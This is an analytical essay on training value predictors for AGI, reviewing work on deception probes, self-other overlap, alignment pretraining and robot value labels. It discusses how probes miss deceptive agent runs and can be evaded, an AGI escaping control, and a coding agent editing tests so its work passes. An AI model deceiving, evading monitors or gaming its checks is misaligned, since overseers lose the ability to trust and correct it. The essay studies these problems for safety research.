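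A common way to train a deception probe is to give the model a pair of instructions, one honest and one dishonest, and label its activity by the instruction it received. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that such probes pick up accidental correlations and flag replies that aren't deceptive. The choice of instructions accounted for 70.6 percent of the variation in how well the probes worked. The researchers infer that the probes had learned something about the intent to deceive and little about the content of particular lies.

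They also compared one general probe with probes matched to particular kinds of deception. They measured AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random deceptive example above a random honest one. The best general probe improved AUC by 0.032, and matched probes by up to 0.108. The second figure is an upper limit because the researchers chose the best probe for each kind after seeing the results. Tests on synthetic data suggest that it is achievable when the kind of deception is known beforehand. These results suggest that "deception" may be too broad a quality for one predictor in Byrnes's scheme.

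*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) found a version of the spoken-words problem. Probes trained only on plain, neutrally worded pairs learned shortcuts and failed after trivial changes to the text. Adding examples in four other styles made the probes work even on styles they hadn't seen. Varied examples can therefore separate a concept from its usual wording, as the extra clips did in the table.

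Another problem was that the probes detected that the model was under instructions to deceive, whether or not the deception succeeded, so they fired even when the output happened to be correct. This is not a serious fault in a value predictor, which has to judge a plan before anyone knows whether it will succeed. But a model told to deceive is in a different situation from an agent that comes up with a deceptive plan because it would help with a task, and a predictor could learn to recognise the first without recognising the second.

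Lie detectors have also failed to generalise from some types of lie to others, according to *Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025), which Anthropic cites in a post on its Alignment Science Blog. Anthropic suggests this may be because researchers trained the detectors on lies that the models would not have told by themselves. If that is right, it counts against labelled video, since the model tells none of the lies in it.

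*AgentDecept* (2026) comes closer to an agent at work. It put nine models under pressure in 477 variants of tasks that use software tools, and compared what each model reported with the record of what it had done. Probes could distinguish the deceptive runs from the others, but they missed many of them when set to raise very few false alarms. An AGI that considers many plans would need such a strict setting, because if one plan in a thousand is deceptive, a false-alarm rate of 5 percent produces about 50 false alarms for every deceptive plan.

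All these probes only monitored the model. A value predictor would also steer the agent, which would keep searching for plans that score well and so would tend to find those the predictor overrates. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* mentions earlier work in which probes were easy to evade. The results support Byrnes's suggestion of checking a concept before relying on it, but they give little reason to trust a predictor just because it does well on clips like its training clips.

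### The first-person problem

Even a predictor that has learned the concept of deception exactly may give the AGI the wrong motive. The programmers want an AGI that dislikes deceiving people, but the labelled clip shows Alice deceiving Bob, so the AGI may learn to dislike deception by anyone. Byrnes calls this the first-person problem. He would congratulate someone whose AGI disliked being deceptive, but if it disliked people being deceptive, he would want it shut down before it escaped control and killed everyone.

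The second kind of AGI is dangerous because people deceive one another every day, and an agent that wanted to stop them could try to control or remove them. It would also have no special reason to be honest itself. Suppose a predictor has one input for deception in general and another for deception by somebody else. The two are always active together in the videos, so each gets a weight of 0.5. The AGI's own lie activates only the first input and scores 0.5 for deception, while another person's lie activates both and scores 1. If the AGI simply tries to keep the total low, it will favor telling one lie to prevent two lies by other people, because that adds 0.5 and avoids 2.

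Byrnes takes seriously the view that an AGI should care about results and not about its own part in them. A person with what he calls impersonal consequentialist preferences pictures a good future and works towards it, without asking who gets the credit. Byrnes blames too much first-person thinking for a lot that he dislikes in human life, such as competing for credit, avoiding blame, and treating harm by omission as less serious than harm by action.

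He still wants an AGI to have first-person preferences, at least until there have been many generations of very reliable AGIs. Such an AGI would consider a bad event much worse if it had caused the event than if it had nothing to do with it. When in doubt, it would tend to do nothing, which is usually the safer mistake. He adds that people already have this idea of responsibility and that it is fairly robust. If somebody built a robot to rob a bank and then blamed the robot, everyone, including the builder, would know that the builder was responsible.

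Such an AGI might let something terrible happen that it could have prevented. Byrnes accepts this risk for the first generations of AGI because he doesn't trust anyone's ability to specify the good future that an impersonal AGI would pursue. The two sides disagree mainly about how accurate the AGI's goals are likely to be. Caution about its own part in events would only hinder an AGI whose goals were exactly right, but it would reduce the damage if those goals were slightly wrong.

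The problem also explains why the mediocre plan uses flourishing rather than helpfulness. Flourishing happens to people, so an AGI could learn it by watching. To find the activity for "I am being helpful", the programmers would have to identify a moment when the AGI was sincerely helping, which can look the same from the outside as pretending to help.

### Turning other people's conduct into one's own

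People seem to move easily from a third-person view to a first-person one. In Byrnes's example, everybody in a group of friends starts wearing green lipstick, and soon another person wants to wear it too. He hopes that research on human social instincts will show how this happens.

His most specific idea depends on how the AGI represents itself. In *The Active Self*, he uses that name for a concept most people have of something inside them that makes their decisions and forms their intentions. An AGI might develop a similar concept. *Rooting Out Free Will Intuitions* suggests a remedy in which programmers look inside the AGI, while it watches Alice help Bob, for the structure that means "Alice is helping Bob". In that structure, they replace Alice with the Active Self and Bob with the AGI's supervisor, and they make the result trigger positive valence.

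Byrnes's theory of motivation gives a reason to expect that such an edit would have a large effect. He distinguishes the thought of a goal from the thought of oneself pursuing it, and the two can have opposite valences. Someone trying to quit smoking may find the thought of a cigarette attractive and the thought of himself smoking unattractive. He can still reach for a packet on impulse. But an elaborate plan, such as driving to a friend's house because the smell of smoke there will weaken his resolve, requires him to think about himself and his own mind. That brings up the unattractive thought, so he tends to drop the plan.

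If an AGI worked this way and had a strongly negative valence on "myself deceiving someone", it would tend to abandon long and careful schemes to deceive people while it was still thinking them up. It could still carry out quick deceptions that it never thought of as deception, or schemes that it described to itself as tact or as protecting somebody.

Byrnes has little hope that the remedy would work. It requires better interpretability than anyone has now, and it assumes that the AGI's idea of itself resembles a person's. He says that a lot could still go wrong.

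One alternative, suggested by a reader, is to show the AGI labelled videos of itself, so that it learns to recognise a character called "AI Joe", whom people describe as honest, and learns that it is Joe. Its goal would then be to act so that people who saw Joe would call him honest, but that goal doesn't cover what people don't see. Another reader pointed out that programmers, unlike evolution, can pause a half-trained agent, test what it has learned and change it, so they don't need a method that works the first time. Byrnes's own fallback is to let the AGI act and to label its actions. He calls this scary, partly because some of the actions could be dangerous.

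### Training a model to treat others as itself

Nobody can test the slot-swapping idea on an AGI, but Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) tried something related on language models. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, they trained models to process text about another person the way they process text about themselves. The idea came from neuroscience, where some studies have found more overlap between representations of self and other in unusually altruistic people, and less in people with psychopathic traits.

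The training text came in pairs. One version told the model that it planned to steal an object and asked which room it would suggest to itself. The other version was the same except that Bob was the thief and the suggestion was for Bob. The researchers ran the model on both, recorded its internal activity at one layer, and trained it to reduce the difference:

loss = average of (activity for self − activity for other)²

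Neither version came with a correct answer, so the model received no labels for honesty.

The test was a story in which a burglar named Bob asks the model which room contains an expensive object that the model also wants to steal. The researchers counted it as deception if the model pointed him to the room with the cheap object. They trained each model five times and tested it after each training run on 250 versions of the story, with rooms and objects that had not appeared in training.

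| Model | Deceptive answers before | When asked to be honest | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 100% | 100% | 9.4% |
| CalmeRys, 78 billion | 100% | 100% | 2.7% |

The models could still distinguish themselves from Bob. In a separate test, they had to say where Bob believed an object was when he and the model had seen it in different places. The two smaller models answered every question correctly, and the largest got 95.2 percent right. Scores on MT-Bench, a general test of conversation, hardly changed for Mistral and fell by about 0.4 points out of 10 for the others.

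The change carried over well to stories with a different name, goal or wording, but less evenly to new situations. In a treasure hunt, the two larger models stopped deceiving altogether, but Mistral still deceived its rival 99.7 percent of the time. In an escape room, Mistral's rate fell from 98.8 to 59.2 percent, and the larger models' rates fell below 7 percent. The researchers also report less deception in a simple simulation where one agent could lure another into a trap.

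It is less clear that overlap caused the honesty. In Gemma, the researchers first measured the difference between self and other in one type of layer and found no change, although the model had become much more honest. They then found a drop in another type of layer. A simpler possibility is that the training made the models likely to name the room with the expensive object, whoever asks. When critics objected to the method, Vaiana replied that the paper was only meant to establish whether the training could remove deception under the experiment's conditions.

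The method also differs from what Byrnes wants because it weakens the distinction between a model's representations of itself and others. He would keep the AGI's representation of itself distinct and attach a preference to it. The training is closer to his theory of human sympathy, in which a predictor trained on a person's own pleasure also responds to Zoe's. The experiment suggests that changing these representations can change what a model does, but it doesn't test whether labels on Alice's conduct can give an agent a preference about its own conduct.

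### Training on texts about AI

A more direct test is to train a model on text about how others behave and then observe what it does. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied only the texts about AI. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most of the material about AI filtered out. Two more were trained on ordinary text plus about 1 percent artificial documents about AI systems in difficult situations. The systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

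The documents were written as news articles, research papers, lectures, science fiction and film summaries. They described what an AI system did and why it rejected the alternative. In the good examples, the system often considered a harmful action before deciding against it.

The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 situations with two possible actions each. In one, the model must design its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' stated goals or, secretly, to the model's own. Of the situations, 2,671 came from articles and similar sources, and the artificial documents covered situations like these. The other 1,503 came from textbooks, and the researchers made no documents for them, to see whether the effect would spread to them.

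| Texts about AI in training | Harmful choices, article questions | Harmful choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most texts about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added texts about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added texts about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Texts about other AI systems thus had a large effect on the model's own choices, including in situations the texts had not covered. Adding good examples helped more than removing bad ones. Adding bad examples had a small effect, which did not spread to the textbook questions.

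The difference persisted after later training. All the models were trained on the same example conversations and preference comparisons, which included safety examples. When then instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model whose initial training included good examples chose the harmful action on 9 percent of the article questions, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text. Developers wouldn't need to start from scratch to get most of this benefit. Without the instruction, models given the good examples only in the last 1 percent of initial training chose the harmful action 15.2 percent of the time, compared with 13.2 percent for those given them throughout. The models trained on good examples lost between 2 and 4 percentage points on average across seven tests of general ability.

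The test was easy in some ways, because the models only had to pick one of two written options, a format they had practised. Tice and colleagues say it measures a model's inclination rather than what the model would do in a long task with real tools. They trained each model only once, the models are far smaller than the leading ones, and the later training left out the reinforcement learning that major developers now use.

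Byrnes's problem is also harder than the one in the experiment because Alice and Bob are human. An AGI could learn a lot about how they behave without concluding anything about itself. The experiment's documents were about AI systems, and the researchers told the model that it was an AI assistant, so the documents already described something like the model. The experiment is a reason to include some videos of well-behaved AI systems, which would be closer to describing the AGI.

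The other difference is between predicting and valuing. A language model at this stage acts by continuing a text, so changing what it expects an AI assistant to do also changes what it does. The AGI Byrnes has in mind chooses plans by their value, so it could learn from the same documents that AI systems are usually honest and still value a profitable lie highly. To extend the result to a value predictor, researchers would have to train one on labelled accounts of what others did, keep it separate from the model's predictions, and use its scores to choose the model's actions.

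They would also need different questions. A model can reject the harmful option either to avoid deceiving anyone itself or to reduce deception in the world, and on most questions both motives lead to the same answer. The motives lead to different answers when the model could stop two people from lying by telling a lie itself.

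## What robot experiments show about labels from video

Robotics researchers already train value predictors on recorded video, with labels for tasks like folding shirts and packing boxes rather than for honesty. A typical predictor takes camera images and an instruction such as "fold the shirt", and estimates how close the robot is to finishing. Researchers then use the estimates to improve the robot's policy, the part of the system that chooses movements. Many recent policies are vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn images and a written instruction into movements.

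A few minutes of video contain thousands of frames, so scoring each one by hand would take too long. Researchers instead compute each frame's label from something easier to get, such as how the attempt ended or how many seconds of it were left.

### Labels from the outcome of an attempt

Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, describes a robot that struggles to fit a portafilter (the handled basket that holds the coffee) into an espresso machine. The mistake may have come much earlier, when the robot grasped the portafilter at the wrong angle. To locate such mistakes, the company trains a value predictor using only the outcomes of whole attempts. An action was probably good or bad depending on whether it raised or lowered the predictor's estimate. The company's paper *π∗0.6* (2025) describes a policy that receives this judgment as an extra input, so it can learn from both good and bad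 actions.

Lv, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ViVa*, give a formula that turns one success-or-failure mark into a label for every frame. It is a Monte Carlo return, the sum of the rewards that followed. For step *t* of an episode with *T* steps:

- after a success, label = (*T* − *t*)/*T*
- after a failure, label = (*T* − *t*)/*T* + 1

At step 4 of 10, the label is 0.6 if the robot went on to succeed and 1.6 if it failed. Lower is better in this formula, but a rise counts as progress in the paper's tests, so the researchers presumably reverse the scale at some point.

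Within a failed episode, the labels keep improving even after the mistake. If the robot drops a box between steps 5 and 6, the label improves from 1.5 to 1.4. The predictor can still learn that the drop was bad, because it trains on many episodes. Suppose a quarter of the episodes that look alike at step 5 end in failure. The average label across all of these episodes is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. If every episode with a dropped box fails, the average label at step 6 with the box on the floor is 1.4. The predictor's estimate therefore worsens from about 0.75 to about 1.4 when the box drops, although nobody marked that moment.

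Lv and colleagues built their predictor from Wan2.2, an existing video generator. They trained it to output the value and to predict the robot's joint positions 50 steps later. The training data included about 20 hours of demonstrations of folding a shirt, packing a box and tidying a paper roll. For comparison, they built their own version of the π∗0.6 predictor, which starts from a vision-language model (a network that answers questions about images) and sorts values into 201 bins.

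The researchers marked milestones and errors in 50 new episodes per task and checked how each predictor responded. They also used each predictor to train a robot.

| Test | Predictor | Shirt | Box | Paper roll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with progress | π∗0.6 version | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| | ViVa | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Milestones detected | π∗0.6 version | 41% | 77% | 70% |
| | ViVa | 99% | 73% | 76% |
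| Errors detected | π∗0.6 version | 50% | 51% | 67% |
| | ViVa | 100% | 61% | 78% |
| Robot's success rate | π∗0.6 version | 70% | 60% | 60% |
| | ViVa | 90% | 70% | 80% |

An event counts as detected if the estimate moves in the right direction by any amount, so a predictor whose estimates moved at random would score about 50 percent. The rebuilt π∗0.6 predictor did no better than that at detecting errors in two of the three tasks, although its estimates correlated highly with progress on boxes. The reported error-detection rates for shirts are all 0, 50 or 100 percent, and those for paper rolls are all multiples of one ninth, so each rate is probably based on a handful of errors.

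Both robots started from a policy that succeeded in 40 percent of attempts on average. Training with the rebuilt predictor raised this to 63 percent, and training with ViVa raised it to 80 percent. Even a predictor that missed many individual errors therefore helped improve the robot.

Part of ViVa's advantage came from what the video generator had already learned. Starting from random parameters instead reduced milestone detection from 73 to 52 percent on boxes and from 76 to 49 percent on paper rolls. This supports Byrnes's idea of starting with unlabelled video. The labels also mattered. Two methods that questioned a vision-language model about occasional frames, with no training on the tasks, had correlations with progress of between −0.10 and 0.50.

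The researchers also tested both predictors on folding trousers, which neither had trained on. ViVa detected 64 percent of milestones and the rebuilt predictor detected 40 percent. The researchers did not test error detection on this task because detecting errors with unfamiliar objects is still difficult without larger-scale training. For a predictor of harm, testing error detection would be more important than testing milestone detection.

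### Labels from the time remaining

Many recordings have no success mark, but they do have timestamps. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RynnValue*, label each frame with the number of seconds until the task was complete:

label = max(0, completion time − time of the frame)

Each frame is labeled with the number of seconds left until the task is complete, so a frame 12 seconds before completion gets 12, and every frame after completion gets 0. An older approach labels each frame with the fraction of the recording that has passed, so the middle of a 20-second task and the middle of a four-minute task both get 0.5. Labeled by seconds remaining, those frames get 10 and 120, which a planner can also use to determine which task will finish sooner.

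Because a computer can calculate these labels, Huang and colleagues could use more than 7,000 hours of recordings from ten collections. They cut the recordings into about 3.1 million clips, each with a written instruction. The labels are correct only if the clip ends when the task is done. The researchers treated the end of each clip as the completion time by default, and trimmed the clips in some collections where the robot kept moving afterwards.

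The predictor receives eight frames of a clip at once. If the frames always come in order and at equal intervals, it can output an evenly falling series of numbers without using the pictures. Its output would then show steady progress even if the robot had just dropped the cup. To prevent this, the researchers picked frames at irregular times and often shuffled them. They also stopped the predictor from using its estimate for one frame to work out the next.

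RynnValue scored a Kendall's τ of 0.704 on 976 recordings from six collections it had not trained on, including failed, mediocre and successful attempts. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs ranked correctly minus the share ranked wrongly, so if no pairs were tied, about 85 percent were in the right order. When trained without shuffling, the predictor scored 0.159, and when trained with evenly spaced frames, it scored 0.207. The same labels produced either a good predictor or a nearly useless one, depending on whether the training left a way to predict the labels without using what the frames showed.

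Robometer, an earlier predictor that also trained on comparisons between attempts, scored 0.655. A version trained only on progress scored 0.292. Huang and colleagues credit much of the difference between their predictor and Robometer to their labels, but the two also differ in data and design.

The error on unfamiliar tasks kept falling as the researchers increased the number of training tasks, but it levelled off early when they used all the tasks and increased only the number of recordings of each. An AGI trained on labelled video might similarly learn more from a hundred kinds of deception than from thousands of examples of one kind.

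### Using the time estimates to guide a robot

Huang and colleagues then used RynnValue to train a two-armed robot on four tasks that the predictor had not seen, such as serving a steak with a spatula. They did not let the predictor decide whether an attempt had succeeded. A human operator decided that, and the robot received −1 for every step until success. The predictor only added a bonus:

bonus = κ(γΦₜ₊₁ − Φₜ)

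Here Φ is minus the estimated time remaining, γ is the discount factor, and κ, which sets the size of the bonus, was 0.1. With no discount, a step that cuts the estimate from 30 seconds to 27 earns a bonus of 0.1 × (−27 + 30) = 0.3. A step that raises the estimate back to 30 earns −0.3, so the robot gains nothing by going back and forth. The bonuses over a whole attempt depend only on the first and last estimates, which limits the damage from a bad estimate.

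| Reward | Success after learning from recordings | Success after learning by practice |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's mark only | 22.5% | 48.8% |
| Mark plus Robometer | 63.8% | 52.5% |
| Mark plus RynnValue | 82.5% | 72.5% |

Each figure is an average over 80 trials, so its typical error is about 5 percentage points. The gaps between RynnValue and Robometer are large enough that they are unlikely to be due to chance.

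A smaller experiment comes closer to Byrnes's idea of a frozen predictor that scores plans. At each decision, a policy with fixed parameters proposed four short sequences of movements, and a world-model generated the future that would follow each one. RynnValue, also frozen, scored these futures, and the robot carried out the proposal whose future scored highest. This raised average success on two tasks from 67.5 to 80 percent, while scoring with Robometer raised it to 72.5 percent. A predictor trained on recordings of real events could thus help a robot choose between generated futures. But with only four proposals to choose from, the robot was unlikely to find one that the predictor badly overrated.

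The researchers also used RynnValue to remove poor segments from demonstrations before training a policy on the rest. Average success rose from 35 to 42.5 percent, even though success on one task, putting a box in a drawer and closing it, fell from 40 percent to zero. Huang and colleagues think the predictor probably discarded useful segments of that task because it had only views from cameras beside the robot, which may not show whether the grip is firm or the box is lined up.

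### When later is not closer

Time-based labels assume that every later frame is nearer the goal, which is wrong when a robot makes a mistake and has to try again. Suppose a robot grips a block with 20 seconds left in the recording, drops it a second later, and grips it again with 10 seconds left. The drop looks like progress because the label goes from 20 seconds to 19.

Pooling the recordings lets a predictor learn that dropping a block causes a delay, because the three frames with the block in the gripper have an average label of about 13.3, while the frame with the dropped block has a label of 19. With only a few comparable recordings, though, the predictor may learn little more than the steady trend they all share.

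In *Beyond Monotonic Progress*, Qin, Lu and colleagues (2026) add a little human labelling to deal with this. People mark the moment when the robot, or the person controlling it, starts to correct a mistake. They don't have to decide when the mistake began or when the recovery ended, which people might judge differently. Away from these moments, a frame of a successful attempt gets the ordinary progress label, *t*/*T*. Near them, the predictor is trained on comparisons, in which a frame from shortly before the trouble, or from after the recovery, should have a higher value than one close to the marked moment.

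For a frame that should score higher, with value V₊, and one that should score lower, with value V₋, the loss is

−*w* log σ((V₊ − V₋)/τ)

As in the formula for deception probes, σ gives a number between 0 and 1, and τ sets how sharp the comparison is. The weight *w* shrinks as the better frame gets further from the marked moment, because the comparison is then less certain to be right. With a weight of 1 and τ = 0.1, values of 0.6 and 0.5 give a loss of about 0.31 if the better frame has the higher value and about 1.31 if it has the lower one, so training raises the better frame's value relative to the other's. The labellers never have to give a number for how bad a mistake was.

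Qin and colleagues trained the predictor on 30 recordings for each of four tasks and tested it on 20 more. It rated frames before a mistake above frames at the correction in 74 percent of comparisons. The researchers' own version of the π∗0.6 predictor did so in 30 percent, and Robometer in 9 percent. But Robometer was the best at ordering the frames of clean, successful attempts, with a correlation of 0.994, so a test on successful recordings alone would have ranked it first.

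The form of the label also mattered. When the researchers lowered the numerical progress labels around each mistake, the predictor got only 49 percent of these comparisons right. Training on comparisons taught it the order of good and bad frames directly.

To test whether this helped a robot, they scored a larger set of imperfect demonstrations and trained policies to copy the better parts. The average success rate was 41 percent when policies copied everything equally, 63 percent when the rebuilt π∗0.6 predictor weighted the demonstrations, and 80 percent when the new predictor did. The rebuilt predictor gave actions that people had identified as bad an average weight of 0.54, while the new one gave them 0.11.

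The method assumes that a correction makes things better. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that it may not fit attempts where the correction fails or where the robot retries in order to explore. The method also needs a visible correction to mark, and a recording of a successful lie would contain none, because the liar never goes back to correct it.

### Labels from goals chosen afterwards

If a robot has to push a puck to point A but pushes it to point B, the recording is still a good demonstration of pushing a puck to B. Andrychowicz and colleagues used this idea in 2017 in a method called hindsight experience replay. As *Preliminary Tests of the Anticipatory Classifier System with Hindsight Experience Replay* (2026) explains, the method replaces the original goal with a state that the agent reached later in the same episode, and rewards the agent for reaching it. This lets an agent that almost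 never reaches its assigned goal learn from its failures.

Choosing the goal afterwards can make a predictor overestimate the chance of success. Suppose a robot throws a ball without aiming, and the ball is equally likely to land in any of ten cups. If the programmer always names the cup it landed in as the goal, every throw in the data succeeds. A predictor trained only on these data will learn that when the goal is cup 3, the ball always lands there, though the true chance is one in ten. *ARCHER* (2018) changes the rewards to counter bias in hindsight experience replay. It refers to hindsight bias in people, the tendency to overestimate how likely an outcome was after learning that it happened.

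Hu and Xu (2026), in *VPFlow*, use goals chosen afterwards to train a value predictor without any bootstrapping. The agent receives −1 for each step before the goal and 0 on reaching it. For a goal *d* steps later in the same recording, the label is

R(*d*) = −(1 − γᵈ)/(1 − γ)

With a discount factor of 0.9, a goal 2 steps away has a label of −1 − 0.9 = −1.9. A goal 10 steps away has a label of −6.5, and no label is below −10. The label depends only on how many steps separate the two frames, so a single recording supplies a label for every pair of an earlier and a later frame. A recording with 100 frames contains 4,950 such pairs.

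The experiments used 30 simulated datasets in which agents move through mazes or handle objects. In 17 of them the agent receives numbers describing the scene, and in the other 13 it receives images. Hu and Xu compared their system with methods that do not plan ahead. On the first group, their system had an average success rate of 63.2 percent, and the best of the other methods had 32.9 percent. On the datasets with images, the rates were 37.6 and 27.5 percent.

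Unlike Byrnes's design, Hu and Xu's VPFlow uses value labels to train the world-model too, and doesn't require it to predict the next observation correctly. When they trained the world-model to predict the next internal state instead, the success rate fell from 78.4 to 28 percent on one set of tasks and from 79.2 percent to zero on another. In the second case, the system had made prediction easy by giving every situation nearly the same representation. The version they tested lacked the safeguards many systems have against this, so the comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of value labels.

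Such a world-model may work well for reaching goals but poorly for Byrnes's purposes. Training pushes it to represent whatever affects the distance to a goal, but little else. It can represent two situations identically if they are equally far from the goal, even if the agent is deceiving somebody in only one of them. A programmer who later wanted to train a deception predictor on the model's internal activity might find nothing in that activity that distinguishes deception from honesty.

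In another result, searching for plans that the predictor rated highly made the agent worse when the search could leave the range of the training data. Without any search, the trained policy succeeded in 28 percent of attempts across the 30 datasets. Success fell to 10 percent when a standard search method could choose any movements. Hu and Xu attribute the drop to movements unlike any in the recordings, which the search found because the predictor overrated them. When they kept the same labels but restricted the search to movements that the policy was likely to produce, success rose to 52.1 percent.

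### Asking a model what a failed attempt achieved

A computer can read off where a puck ended up, but there is often no record of what a robot achieved in a kitchen. In *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use a vision-language model to get this information. For example, a robot told to put a green container in a bowl might put a roll of tape in the bowl instead. From the video and a list of the objects in the scene, the model generates a new instruction that matches what the robot did, "put the tape in the bowl".

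The researchers used this to train a policy directly, without a separate value predictor. They started from GRPO, a standard method that compares a group of attempts at the same instruction and strengthens the actions in those that did better than the group's average. If all eight attempts in a group fail, they get the same reward and the policy learns nothing. In the new method, the vision-language model scores all eight attempts again under the new instruction, giving 1 for success, 0 for failure and 0.5 if the outcome is unclear. Some attempts now score above average, so the policy can learn from them.

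The initial policy never succeeded at one simulated task, closing a microwave. With GRPO alone, nearly all its attempts were discarded and its success rate stayed at zero. With the new labels, the researchers could use almost 80 percent of the groups of attempts, and the success rate reached 60 percent after 60 training steps. The policy had also trained on related tasks, such as pulling the microwave door open, and Xu and colleagues suspect it reused what it had learned about doors and microwaves.

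On a broader set of simulated tasks, the method needed about 6 training steps to match GRPO's performance after 30. On a physical robot, the success rate for putting the green container in the bowl rose from zero to 56 percent within 160 attempts, while GRPO reached 22 percent. A person still judged whether each attempt had achieved the original task.

Several checks suggest that the improvement came from the content of the labels. Random rewards also make the attempts in a group differ, but they helped very little. In a later test on the microwave task, the researchers kept the recordings and rewards but swapped the new instructions between groups, and success fell from 94 percent to zero. Letting the model answer "nothing" or "unsure" also improved the results, because otherwise it invented an achievement when the robot had only waved its arm near an object. People who label video for an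 AGI should probably have the same options.

The method teaches a robot how to bring about outcomes, but the new instruction doesn't indicate whether they are worth bringing about. If a robot knocks a vase off a table, "knock the vase off the table" accurately describes what happened, so the attempt counts as a success under that instruction. A capable robot may need to know how vases get knocked over to avoid doing it, but the label marking that outcome as bad has to come from another source.

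### From human video to robots

Byrnes's labelled videos would mostly show people, so a predictor trained on them would have to apply what it learned from human conduct to a machine's. The robot experiments provide only indirect evidence on whether it could. Huang and colleagues trained RynnValue partly on 338,234 first-person recordings of people using their hands, about a fifth of their original episodes, and it worked on robots that were not in its training data. But the rest of that data came from real and simulated robots, and the main tests don't show how much the human recordings contributed.

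The video generator behind ViVa had also learned from large video collections before it received any robot labels. This shows that general knowledge of how scenes change can help a value predictor, but not that a label on a person's action transfers to a robot's action. In December 2025, Physical Intelligence published work on how transfer from human videos to robot tasks emerges as its models grow. The work is about policies, which choose movements, so it bears on value predictors only indirectly.

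Better results on these tasks would not solve the first-person problem. The time until a slice of bread is in the basket is the same whether a person or a robot is holding it, so a predictor of that time can ignore who is acting, and a good one probably should. But a preference against lying oneself requires distinguishing one's own actions from those of others.

### Honesty and harm

These results are good evidence that easily made labels for visible, physical success can be used to train useful value predictors. Robots did better with the predictors in several laboratories, and the labels were made in different ways. None of the experiments trained a separate predictor for deception or for harm to people.

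The rules that Lv and colleagues used to mark failures contain the nearest thing to a harm label. A shirt-folding attempt failed if the robot damaged the garment, and a box-packing attempt failed if it damaged the box. An attempt also failed if it took more than 300 seconds. A torn shirt and a slowly folded one get the same mark, so the labels don't train the predictor to treat tearing as worse than being slow. Byrnes's bank of predictors would need a separate mark for damage.

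Labels based on time are less closely related to harm. If a robot breaks a glass during a task but loses no time, every frame gets the same label as in a careful attempt. Huang and colleagues mention safety as a cost that later versions could include.

A programmer could add a label for broken glass without changing the methods much, since it usually shows up on camera. Deception is harder to label because the evidence may not be in the video. Suppose a robot cracks a plate, puts it at the bottom of a stack and reports that all the plates are clean and undamaged. An inspector might find the crack the next day and label the recording as a lie. But the same recording could come from a robot that never noticed the crack. A predictor given only the recording would give both robots the same score, however many inspected stacks it trained on.

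The predictors in Byrnes's proposal would have more information, because their input is the AGI's internal activity. If the robot's world-model represented the crack while the robot prepared its report, a predictor could in principle distinguish the lie from the mistake. The robot experiments don't test this, since their predictors use images, instructions and sometimes the positions of the robot's joints. To test it, researchers would need recordings of a robot's internal activity during both honest and dishonest reports, and labels from someone who had checked the plates.

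## Labelling what the agent itself did

If nobody solves the first-person problem, Byrnes's fallback is to let the AGI act and to label its actions. In the cracked plate example, the predictor would then learn from the robot's own internal activity when it lied, so it wouldn't have to transfer a judgement from Alice to the robot.

Most evidence about such labels comes from language models, because developers already train them on verdicts about the models' output. These verdicts come from programs that check finished work and from people.

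### Verdicts from programs

When a maths problem has a known answer, a program can compare the last line of a solution with that answer. A program can also run tests on code, or check that every line of a formal proof follows from earlier lines by fixed rules. These checks are fast and consistent, but incomplete. Comparing answers doesn't check the steps before the last line. Tests cover only the inputs that somebody thought to include. A proof checker examines every line of the proof, but it doesn't check whether the theorem was stated as intended.

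An agent can exploit the difference between passing the tests and completing the task. Suppose a coding agent attempts 100 tasks. It cheats on 30 by editing the tests so that they pass, and it attempts the other 70 honestly and succeeds on 40 of them. Its success rate is 70 percent if the checker only looks at whether the tests pass, but 40 percent if cheating counts as failure.

The choice matters even more for a value predictor. An honest attempt has an average label of 40/70, or about 0.57, under both rules. The plan "edit the tests" has a label of 1 under the first rule and 0 under the second. A predictor trained under the first rule will therefore learn to rate cheating as the best plan available, even though its labels correctly record what the checker found.

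### One verdict, many steps

A checker gives one verdict on a whole solution, which may have dozens of steps. A programmer could label every step with that verdict, as in the chess example, but then a good step followed by a blunder would get a bad label.

Language models allow a more precise method. A program cuts the solution off after some step, has the model finish it eight times, and checks all eight answers. The step's label is the fraction that are right, so 6 of 8 gives 0.75. If only 2 of 8 are right after the next step, that step gets 0.25 and probably contains a mistake. Each label has a typical error of about 0.15, so a drop from 0.75 to 0.25 is probably real, but a drop to 0.625 could easily be chance.

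In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) used this method to train a model that scores each step of a solution. They tried soft labels, which are the fraction of continuations that reach the right answer, and hard labels, which are 1 if any continuation does. To test the hard labels, they judged 160 steps from school maths problems by hand. With four continuations per step, the labels matched their judgements 86 percent of the time.

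More continuations made the hard labels worse, because a flawed step got more chances to reach the right answer by luck. If the model recovers from a mistake one time in ten, the mistake has a 34 percent chance of being labelled good with four continuations and 57 percent with eight.

The step scores were still useful for training. Mistral-7B, a small language model, solved 28.6 percent of a set of competition problems before reinforcement learning. Training with one score for the whole solution raised this to 31.3 percent, and training with a score for each step instead raised it to 33 percent. On easier school problems, accuracy rose from 77.9 percent to 81.8 percent with whole-solution scores and to 84.1 percent with step scores.

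An example from a Hungarian school exam shows what step scores can add. An arithmetic sequence starts at 18, and its first six terms have the same sum as its first seven. The seventh term is therefore 0, so the difference between terms is −3 and the 13th term is −18. A model trained to score whole solutions gave 0.73 to a correct solution and 0.84 to an incorrect one that ended with −8. The step-scoring model gave the incorrect solution 0.99 for its first line, 0.53 for the line with the addition error, and 0.38 for later lines. Wang, Li and colleagues chose this example to illustrate their method, so it doesn't show how often the method works.

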